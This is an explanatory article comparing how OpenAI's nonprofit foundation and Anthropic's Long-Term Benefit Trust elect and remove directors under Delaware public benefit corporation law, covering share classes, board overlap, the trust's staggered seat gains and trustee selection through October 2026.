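# OpenAI's foundation control and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared

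## The two companies and the legal devices they use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading American developers of artificial intelligence. Both are for-profit companies incorporated in Delaware as public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the financial interests of stockholders. Each company also gives a separate body, charged with protecting that purpose, the power to elect directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors.

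OpenAI's mission, as given in *Our structure*, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that could do most of the work people do. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a fuller version, which adds "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules, defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. OpenAI's wording describes a result for the world, while Anthropic's also describes how the company should work toward one. Both are broad enough that two honest directors could disagree about whether to release a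 risky and profitable model, so much depends on who the directors are and whom they answer to.

The main dates are these:

- 8 December 2015: OpenAI filed the certificate of OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit.
- 2019: The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors in this "capped-profit" arm could earn returns only up to a ceiling.
- 2021: Seven co-founders, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, started Anthropic. Its first investment documents already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee".
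- 2023: Anthropic turned the planned committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust and issued the trust its own class of stock.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, as the board's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported as a record public offering.

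The two companies reached similar arrangements from opposite starting points. OpenAI was a charity that added a business, and its disputes have been about how much control the charity would keep. In May 2025, OpenAI said that its cap on profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many companies competing. Anthropic was a business from the start, so its founders and investors had to agree to give up some of their power.

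### How a Delaware company chooses its leaders

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the board of directors, normally at a yearly meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. The board then runs the company or supervises those who do. The State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions.

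Stockholders therefore have no direct say over who is chief executive, but they do have power over the directors who decide. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need a cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back in the post four days later. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats the episode as a warning that formal powers of oversight may be weaker than they look.

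Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and with care on someone else's behalf. Under Delaware's "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. So a stockholder who dislikes what directors are doing will generally have more success voting them out than suing them.

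Delaware largely lets a company decide who gets a vote. A corporation may issue several classes of stock, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows each class full, limited or no voting power, along with special rights. The company must set out these powers in its certificate, as the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter requires, or in a board resolution where the certificate authorizes one. A familiar use of this freedom is to give founders more votes per share. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a teaching text, cites Facebook and Google, whose founders received shares with ten votes each while the public's shares carry one vote or none.

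OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a less familiar device. A certificate may reserve one or more board seats for the holders of a particular class of stock, and normally only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Ten-vote shares give founders less control as they sell them or as the company issues more of the other kind, but a single share can fill a reserved seat however many others exist. OpenAI's Class N stock, which the foundation holds, and Anthropic's Class T stock, which the trust holds, both carry the power to fill reserved seats. OpenAI departs from the normal rule on removal. Its foundation alone appoints the directors but does not have the exclusive right to remove them, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the company's restructuring. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)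 reports that Anthropic also has a weighted share, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, which the seven co-founders hold through a company called Founder LLC.

A company can amend its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board usually adopts a resolution proposing the change, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. If the change would damage the special rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it. A company can write a higher threshold into its certificate, and removing that threshold then requires the same higher vote. The holder of a special class can therefore ordinarily veto the loss of its own powers, but whether this is true at OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the exact terms each company has written.

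### What PBC status adds, and what it leaves out

In an ordinary corporation, according to the state's guide, directors should look for the legal and ethical course that will produce the best outcome for stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the specific public benefit in its certificate. At least every two years, the company must also give stockholders a statement of the board's goals for that benefit and how far the company has met them. It doesn't have to share the statement with anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it. However, OpenAI promised in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions on its recapitalization, to issue fully public reports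 at least once a year.

In practice, the duty to balance works more like a permission. The law treats a director as having met it if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board can rely on that protection if investors challenge its decision to hold back a lucrative model on safety grounds, but also if it releases the same model early for the money. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so members of the public cannot sue them for neglecting that benefit.

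Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have no duty to put the charitable mission first unless the certificate changed the default. The certificate OpenAI adopted does change it for safety and security questions, on which directors may consider only the mission.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI completed its recapitalization, it valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, so a 2% stake was worth roughly $10 billion. Anthropic's threshold fell when it listed. At the offer price of $83 a share, its outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion and a 2% stake would have cost some $22 billion, but the $2 million alternative now comes to about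 24,000 shares. A charity or a wealthy critic could buy that many. They would still have to persuade a court that no sensible person could have approved the decision. Most stockholders with the means to sue are also more likely to complain that the company has earned too little than that it has given too little weight to humanity's interests.

The foundation's stake in OpenAI puts it far above the threshold, so it could in principle bring a suit of this kind itself. Anthropic's trust holds one Class T share with a very small financial claim, so it almost certainly could not sue and would have to rely on its power to replace directors.

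Board elections are the bigger gap in the PBC form. PBC status by itself gives nobody outside the company a vote, so stockholders elect the board as they would in any other corporation. If a majority of them stops supporting the mission, they can replace the directors who take it seriously, and the new board can legally strike a different balance. The stockholders can then approve an amendment that rewrites the public benefit itself. Anthropic gave much the same reason for creating its trust. It explained that the PBC form gave its directors latitude to consider the public but did not make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests, because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors all belong to stockholders.

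OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs under the same statute, but OpenAI Group is also controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), nonetheless judged Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation and suggested that it could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors may well react that way, but the judgment is hard to defend as a comparison of legal constraints.

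### A nonprofit corporation and a purpose trust

The bodies that hold the special shares have different legal forms. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation. Like a business corporation, it has a certificate of incorporation and a board, but it has no stock and therefore no stockholders to elect its directors or collect its profits. It may own valuable property, including shares in a company, if it uses that property for its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the original articles of OpenAI, Inc., under which the organization does not exist for "the private gain of any person". Under the agreement with California, the foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public as its beneficiaries.

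The public is too large a group to go to court easily, so charity law has a public official act on its behalf. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has a supervisory role, because the foundation does business and holds charitable assets in that state. OpenAI first proposed removing its business from the nonprofit's oversight, but changed the plan after both offices intervened.

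Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, not a corporation. In a trust, a person or company hands property to trustees, who must manage it as the trust agreement directs. Most trusts exist for named people, such as a donor's children, who can sue a trustee who mismanages the property. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named people. Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock, and its aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of those it affects.

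Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the trust, describe its structure in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The design calls for five voting trustees. A separate Delaware trust institution holds narrow administrative powers, mainly to keep the arrangement under Delaware law. Because the trust has no beneficiary who could sue to enforce the agreement, someone else must be able to, and Delaware's statute on purpose trusts lets a trust's drafters choose who. Anthropic's agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough.

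That choice creates the sharpest legal difference between the two bodies. A state attorney general with no stake in OpenAI can challenge the foundation's directors if they neglect their mission, whereas the enforcers Morley and colleagues name for Anthropic's trust are the company whose board the trustees are meant to watch and investors with money in it. Because the trust's purpose includes stockholders' interests, those investors could even use their enforcement right to argue that the trustees had given those interests too little weight. However, an attorney general answers to voters, has many other charities to watch and is not obliged to act. The trust's lawyers present private enforcement as a check on the trustees' independence, which is a reasonable aim for a body that otherwise chooses its own members.

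The two companies differ on four questions. The first is who chooses the directors, and who chooses the people who choose them. The second is who can overrule those people, since the power to fill a board is much weaker if stockholders can vote to cancel it. Anthropic's design lets a large enough supermajority do so without the trustees' consent. The third is whether the foundation or trust can surrender its shares or agree to weaker ones, and whether anyone outside the company hears about it beforehand. The fourth is what happens when the judgment of the foundation or trust conflicts with employees and investors and a lot of money is at stake. On that question, the record since 2023 is better evidence than the documents.

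## Who elects and removes the companies' directors

OpenAI's foundation fills every seat on the company's board, and Anthropic's trust fills four of seven. These numbers don't show who else can remove a director or whether the trust needs anyone's permission to fill any of its four seats.

### OpenAI: one voter for every seat

The memorandum that the foundation signed with the California Attorney General gives the foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the foundation holds its Class N stock. Other shareholders therefore have no vote in electing directors, however large their stake. The Class N stock may well consist of a single share. According to Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate of 28 October 2025 authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, which would be consistent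 with one Class N share added to a round number of other shares.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's prior written approval to issue more Class N stock or to create any other share that votes on the election of directors. This keeps the company from weakening the foundation's power by creating rival voters. The one exception is Class B, an ordinary class of stock. The company may authorize more of it, and may issue it in acquisitions and similar deals, without asking the foundation.

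The memorandum gives the foundation's board "the power and authority" to remove company directors, but does not call that power "sole." Delaware's attorney general made the same distinction a day later in her conditions, published by Delaware News (2025), which give the nonprofit the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors "as well as the power to remove" them. Not For Private Gain (2026) kept the distinction in its September review of how OpenAI had followed the agreements. The campaign's view that other stockholders share the removal power is probably right, because two sets of government lawyers are unlikely to have omitted the same word by accident. Neither state's document identifies those stockholders or the vote they would need.

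Under Delaware's default rule, only the class that elects a director can remove that person without cause. Removal for cause takes a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections. If Class N were the only such stock, the foundation would hold both powers and the missing word would make no difference. So either OpenAI's certificate expressly gives other stockholders a right of removal, or it treats their shares as voting on directors in some circumstances. The exception for Class B suggests the second explanation, since Class B would not need an exemption from a rule about shares that vote on directors if it never voted on them. The exception could also have a simpler purpose, such as letting Class B elect the board if the foundation ever gives up its special shares.

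Even if investors can remove directors, they cannot choose the replacements, because only the foundation can appoint directors. If investors removed a director who had blocked a lucrative product, the foundation could appoint someone with the same views, or even the same person if the certificate allows it. Investors could therefore use the power to harass the board more than to control it, though a director who expects to be voted out may be more accommodating in the meantime.

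If the foundation can vote its 26% stake on removal and a simple majority is enough, the other holders would need about 68% of the remaining stock to remove a director over the foundation's opposition. If the certificate requires two-thirds, they would need about 90%, which means near-unanimity among investors and employees with quite different interests.

### Two OpenAI boards with mostly the same members

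When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, it avoided having two rival governing bodies by giving the foundation and the company largely the same directors. Neowin reported that all of the foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board. The California memorandum makes an exception for the chair of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, who was Zico Kolter at the time of the agreement. The chair may not be a company director, but may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive. The memorandum also required at least one more foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year, by late October 2026.

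Directors who serve on both boards have two sets of duties and must take yearly training on the difference. The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a director has such a relationship. A seat on the foundation's board does not disqualify anyone, so the requirement separates directors from OpenAI's management but not from the foundation's board.

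The OpenAI foundation's elections are unusual because most of the people who cast its vote also sit on the company board they would be disciplining. A controlling stockholder ordinarily uses its votes to discipline a board made up of other people.

### How Anthropic's trust reached a majority

Anthropic's trust gained its board seats in stages. Under the company's 2023 certificate, the trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Each stage began on a fixed date or after the company had raised a certain amount of money, whichever came first. For the last stage, the two possible dates were 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

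The funding trigger gave the trust more power as Anthropic raised more money and faced more of the investor pressure the trust was meant to offset. Anthropic had raised roughly $13.7 billion by November 2024, but the eight months began only when the board, on which the trust's directors were still a minority, made a formal determination. If the board did so promptly, the trust had the right to elect a majority by mid-2025 at the latest. It did not have a majority in place until April 2026.

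The trust first appointed Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and then Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former executive at Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump administration, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not attribute his appointment to the trust. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) inferred in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had appointed him, by eliminating the other seats. On 14 April 2026 the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. This supports the inference, because a majority required four trust appointees and only these four directors fit.

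By then the board had grown to seven seats, which let the trust reach a majority without displacing anyone. On a five-seat board, three trust seats would have left only two for Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred stock (the kind that private investors usually buy) had elected.

The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the trust. The certificate in force at the time gave the chief executive a casting vote in a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei and the two other directors not elected by the trust could therefore carry an ordinary decision against the trust's three. The trust went at least four months without using its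 legal right to a majority, while the company prepared the largest stock offering on record. It may have had good reasons to take its time over a seat that would soon come under public scrutiny.

Another unpublished document, a "Voting Agreement", may limit the trust's choices. The certificate from before the listing indicates that the trust is a party to it, and loops points out that it could bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. Such agreements among a private company's investors usually end when the company lists, but they don't have to.

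### Anthropic's seven seats after the listing

Anthropic reorganized its stock for the listing, which changed who elects one of its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of stock, all of them common. Preferred holders therefore no longer elect a director of their own, and the general stockholders now elect the director for Razavi's old seat. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which is based on a draft of the prospectus, reports that the trust elects four directors and the holders of Class A and Class F stock elect three. Those three were to be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone the company had not yet named.

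| Seat | Who elects it | Director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class A and Class F holders | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| 2 | Class A and Class F holders | Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board |
| 3 | Class A and Class F holders | Not named in the September draft |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, lead independent director |
| 5 | The trust | Chris Liddell, safety and risk committee |
| 6 | The trust | Vas Narasimhan, safety and risk committee |
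| 7 | The trust, perhaps with a committee's consent | Vacant on 7 October 2026 |

The committee roles come from a Reuters account of the October filing, which the Utah news site KSL carried. The only outside directors it mentions are the same three.

Anyone who buys a Class A share can vote on the first three seats, but the founders' Class F share settles the result. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it, so four people can fill all three seats. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) states that nobody will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and his six co-founders. The founders have this control while owning roughly an eighth of the company. Their holdings add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, some of them in the form of options, based on the share counts that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* takes from the amended prospectus.

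The founders also control removal from these three seats. Neither of the Amodeis depends on the trust for a board seat, but four of the seven founders could remove either one, and the five founders who are not directors have enough votes to do it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relays a warning from the prospectus that the arrangement could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors. In fact, public investors can't remove any director unless the founders or the trust agree.

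Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once favoured such staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies have moved to yearly elections. Stockholders normally need cause to remove directors with staggered terms, so public investors would gain real votes on the three general seats just as those votes became harder to use.

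The comparison in outline, with the uncertain points marked, looks like this:

| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Seats that the foundation or trust fills | All | Four of seven, one perhaps subject to a committee's consent |
| Who elects the rest | There are no others | Class A and Class F holders, with the founders in the majority |
| Who can remove directors | The foundation, and probably other stockholders by an undisclosed vote | The trust for its own directors, with the same doubt about one seat; Class A and Class F holders for the other three |
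| Terms | The California memorandum sets none | Staggered three-year terms after the Class F share is gone |
| Vacancies | The foundation fills them | The trust fills its own seats; one stood empty from May until at least 7 October 2026 |

Delaware law also lets the remaining directors elected by a class fill a vacant seat belonging to that class, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise. The trust's three sitting directors at Anthropic might therefore have been able to choose a fourth themselves.

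### Does the trust need permission for its fourth director?

Accounts of the prospectus differ on how the seventh director is chosen. The Straits Times, The Tech Portal and an NPR story that appears on HeadTopics as *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* all report that the trust chooses four directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reworking of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. In this version, the company cannot appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

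The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "Class T directors" who together make up "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. Three of seven seats would not be a majority, so there must be four Class T seats, and the seventh director must hold one of them. A consent requirement may still apply, because the cover describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove these directors, and a lawyer would choose that word if one seat worked differently.

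The two versions are compatible. A reporter who counted Class T seats would arrive at four, and one who read the detailed terms would notice a condition on the fourth. HeadTopics is a weak source by itself because its newsroom and an AI tool compiled the article from other outlets' reports. It also says that "the trust and Class T shareholders" nominate the seventh director, which is muddled because the trust is the only Class T shareholder. But a veto by the nominating committee is such a specific detail that it seems unlikely to be a mistake. The prudent reading is that the trust can certainly fill three seats alone and may have to negotiate the fourth.

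If the condition exists, it matters most while the seat is empty, because the board is then split three to three and the committee can keep it that way by withholding its consent. Once the seat is filled, the four Class T directors could act together to replace the nominating committee's members and then obtain any consent the trust needed. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, though the certificate or bylaws may fix who serves. If the fourth director began to side with management, however, the trust could not remove him or her without the committee's consent, and the three directors it fully controlled would be one vote short of a majority.

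### Controlled-company status

The make-up of that committee depends partly on Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave executive pay and the selection of board candidates to independent directors. It relaxes these requirements for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors, but still requires an independent audit committee.

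Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News and KSL. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. As an executive, she could not serve on the committee if it had to be fully independent.

The exemption is usually defended on the grounds that a controlling stockholder will pick the directors whatever a committee recommends, so the committee's independence matters little. That reasoning fits Anthropic badly. The trust is the controlling holder, but the exemption has allowed a member of management to sit on the committee. If the committee can also veto the trust's fourth director, then Anthropic's claim to be under the trust's control has helped put one of its founders in a position to limit that control. She would still need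 at least one ally on the committee to block anything. HeadTopics is the only source for the prediction that the founders will control the committee.

OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general requires the company to have audit, compensation and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. If OpenAI Group listed on Nasdaq, the foundation's right to appoint the whole board would presumably make it a controlled company too, but using the exemption for controlled companies, as Anthropic has, would break the memorandum, which can end only if both parties consent in writing.

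### Replacing a chief executive

Neither the foundation nor the trust can directly dismiss its company's chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes of Anthropic's trust. That decision belongs to the company's board.

At OpenAI the steps are short:

1. A majority of the foundation's board decides that the company needs a new chief executive.
2. If a majority of the company's board agrees, it dismisses the chief executive and appoints a successor.
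3. If it doesn't, the foundation removes as many company directors as it needs to and appoints replacements, and the new board holds the vote.

If all seven members of a company board opposed the foundation, it would have to replace four of them to gain a majority. The memorandum requires the foundation to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in its Class N rights or in control of the company, but not before replacing directors. A majority of the directors would still have to be independent, and the new directors would have a duty to use their own judgment rather than follow instructions.

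The overlap between the boards complicates this. Suppose the foundation has eight directors, all of whom except Kolter also form the company's board, and each person votes the same way on both boards. If four of the seven company directors want to keep the chief executive and three want a change, Kolter's vote can only bring the foundation to a four-four tie, and the proposal fails. If four of the seven want a change, the company's board can act without the special shares. So with only one outsider, the foundation's power over the board never alters the result.

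California required the foundation to have a second director from outside the company's board by late October 2026, which makes a small difference. The company's board would then have six members. If they split three to three, the dismissal would fail there, but the two outsiders could join the three in favour to form a five-to-three majority at the foundation and replace one of the opponents. With a third outsider, the foundation could overrule a three-to-two majority on the company's board. The right to appoint the whole board becomes an independent check only as more of the people who exercise it sit outside that board. Directors who serve on both boards could vote differently in each role, and their training is meant to help them do so, but it would take unusual discipline.

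Anthropic's trustees have no such overlap to contend with, but they have fewer seats. Their steps are these:

1. The trustees decide that they want a change. Three of five would be enough if they act by simple majority.
2. If all four Class T directors agree, they dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three.
3. If one of the four refuses, the trust removes that director, elects another and waits for the new board to vote.

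That applies to a full board. With the seventh seat empty, as it was in October, the trust's three directors would face three others, and a tied motion fails. Chief executive Dario Amodei's casting vote would not matter, because the old certificate denied it to him where he had a conflict of interest, and he plainly has one over his own job. Delaware law doesn't automatically bar a director from voting on his own dismissal as an officer, but Amodei might abstain, and the trust's directors would then win by three to two. If he voted, the trust would have to fill the empty seat before it could win, and might need a committee that includes his sister to approve the director with the deciding vote.

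Anthropic's trust could end Dario Amodei's employment, but he would remain a director for as long as four founders wanted him there, because he holds one of the three seats that the general stockholders elect. His successor would have no seat unless the founders gave up one of theirs or the trust gave up one of its four. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, could remove its chief executive from the job and from any seat on the company's board in the same week.

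## Who chooses the foundation's directors and the trustees

The OpenAI Foundation's directors elect one another, and the sitting trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new trustees. Lawyers call such boards self-perpetuating, and many charities and universities have them. This method keeps investors from picking their own overseers, but nobody outside the board or trust can vote them out if they become complacent. A court can step in if directors or trustees breach their duties, but not merely because they chose their colleagues badly.

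### How the foundation's directors elect one another

OpenAI's nonprofit attached its bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general. A nonprofit's members elect its board, much as stockholders do in a business. OpenAI's bylaws make the directors the only members, so the directors elect the board. Anyone who joins the board automatically becomes a member and stops being one on leaving it.

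Under these bylaws, the members elect directors every year by a majority of the votes of those present, with no limit on re-election. They also fill vacancies for the rest of the term. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause, and can do so without a meeting or prior notice if enough members to carry the vote sign a written consent. A bare majority of the board could therefore remove a colleague who learned of it afterwards.

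Only the members can amend the bylaws, and they have evidently done so since 2017, because the old text capped the board at seven directors and the foundation had eight in October 2025. Other rules may have changed too, though a nonprofit without stockholders or outside members has few other people to give the vote to. California's conditions limit the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's, but they let the foundation choose the people.

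The nonprofit's founding certificate irrevocably dedicates the organization's property to its charitable purposes and bars any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director. American charities may still pay directors reasonably for their work, but no director can take a share of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. That ban would not by itself cover fees or stock that the operating company gives its own directors, and most of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board.

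### The foundation's board and its overlap with the company's

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes the list of eight foundation directors that OpenAI published at the recapitalization. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince joined "OpenAI's boards", a plural that suggests seats at both the foundation and the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, followed in September 2026. If nobody has left, the foundation has eleven directors:

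| Foundation director | Background | Also a company director? |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
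| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Co-founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes |
| David Vélez | Co-founder of the digital bank Nubank | Probably |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Probably |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | No |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, on the best evidence |

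OpenAI described everyone on the 2025 list except Altman as independent. Altman has a vote in the body that can replace the directors who decide whether he keeps his job, while Dario Amodei has no such vote in Anthropic's trust. Altman was also among the directors in the 2017 filing, when the board was much smaller and included Elon Musk. Of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023, only D'Angelo is on the current list.

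OpenAI appears to have met, with about seven weeks to spare, California's deadline of late October 2026 for a second foundation director without a company seat. This depends on Christiano's position, which sources describe differently. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes him as a foundation director who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he was joining "the OpenAI nonprofit board". The foundation's headline also names only its own board, although the foundation had referred to boards in the plural for Vélez and Vince. Axios probably mistook the observer's role for a full seat.

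Christiano's arrival makes the foundation slightly more independent of the company. Nine people sit on both boards, while he and Kolter sit only on the foundation's. If the nine split five to four, the two of them could side with the four and outvote the majority, but they could not overturn a six-to-three majority.

Kolter and Christiano also depend on the people they are meant to check. If the 2017 rules still apply, both need their colleagues' votes every year to keep their seats, and nine of the eleven voters are probably directors of the company. The memorandum protects the two positions but not the people in them, so a majority that found Christiano troublesome could replace him with someone milder who also had no seat on the company's board.

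In his statement, he warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour they can verify. His appointment is some evidence that the foundation's directors want expert scrutiny, although he is also a former OpenAI employee.

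He has a potential conflict of interest because he has served as a senior technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement includes a promise that he will recuse himself in connection with an advisory post of that title. Recusal makes sense for a regulator's adviser, but it could also remove one of only two outsiders from a discussion.

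Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker she thought the settlement with the states protected the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. Under those proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little real control of the business. But with so many directors sitting on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also cautioned that outsiders can't easily tell how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

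OpenAI says the foundation is a separate nonprofit that runs its own charitable operations and keeps control of the company. The foundation's two directors who don't sit on the company's board partly address Aprill's concern. The yearly training on directors' duties does less to address it, because a director who understands those duties may still find it hard to vote against a company growth plan at a foundation meeting after approving it at a company meeting that morning.

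### How Anthropic's trust chooses its trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that its founders took part in the selection. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account, describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They were Christiano, the researcher who has now joined OpenAI's foundation; Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zachary Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures; and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

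Since then the existing trustees have selected new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026. Consultation does not give the company a veto, and it has not claimed one. But its managers could discourage a candidate before any vote, and trustees who work closely with them may not want to start a new colleague's term with a dispute. The OpenAI Foundation has no equivalent rule, and has little need for one while OpenAI's chief executive has a vote on its board.

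Because terms last one year, the trustees can end a colleague's service simply by not renewing the appointment. They appear to have renewed appointments freely. Bahl and Robinson, two of the first five trustees, served until January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, so the trust must have kept them on well beyond a single year. Anthropic's July announcement describes how trustees join and what they may earn, but not how one could be removed mid-term.

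By 21 October 2026 the trust had these members, as listed by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

| Trustee | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | 2023 | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security; earlier posts at the National Security Council and State Department |
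| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014; Nobel laureate in economics |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard physicist and former dean of science; adviser to the US government through the JASON group |
| Vacant | Since August 2026 | |

Only Shah remains from the group that Anthropic and its founders selected. The trustees in office at the time chose the other three, with the company's advice. The founders' direct influence has therefore faded, although their choices shaped the group that made the later appointments.

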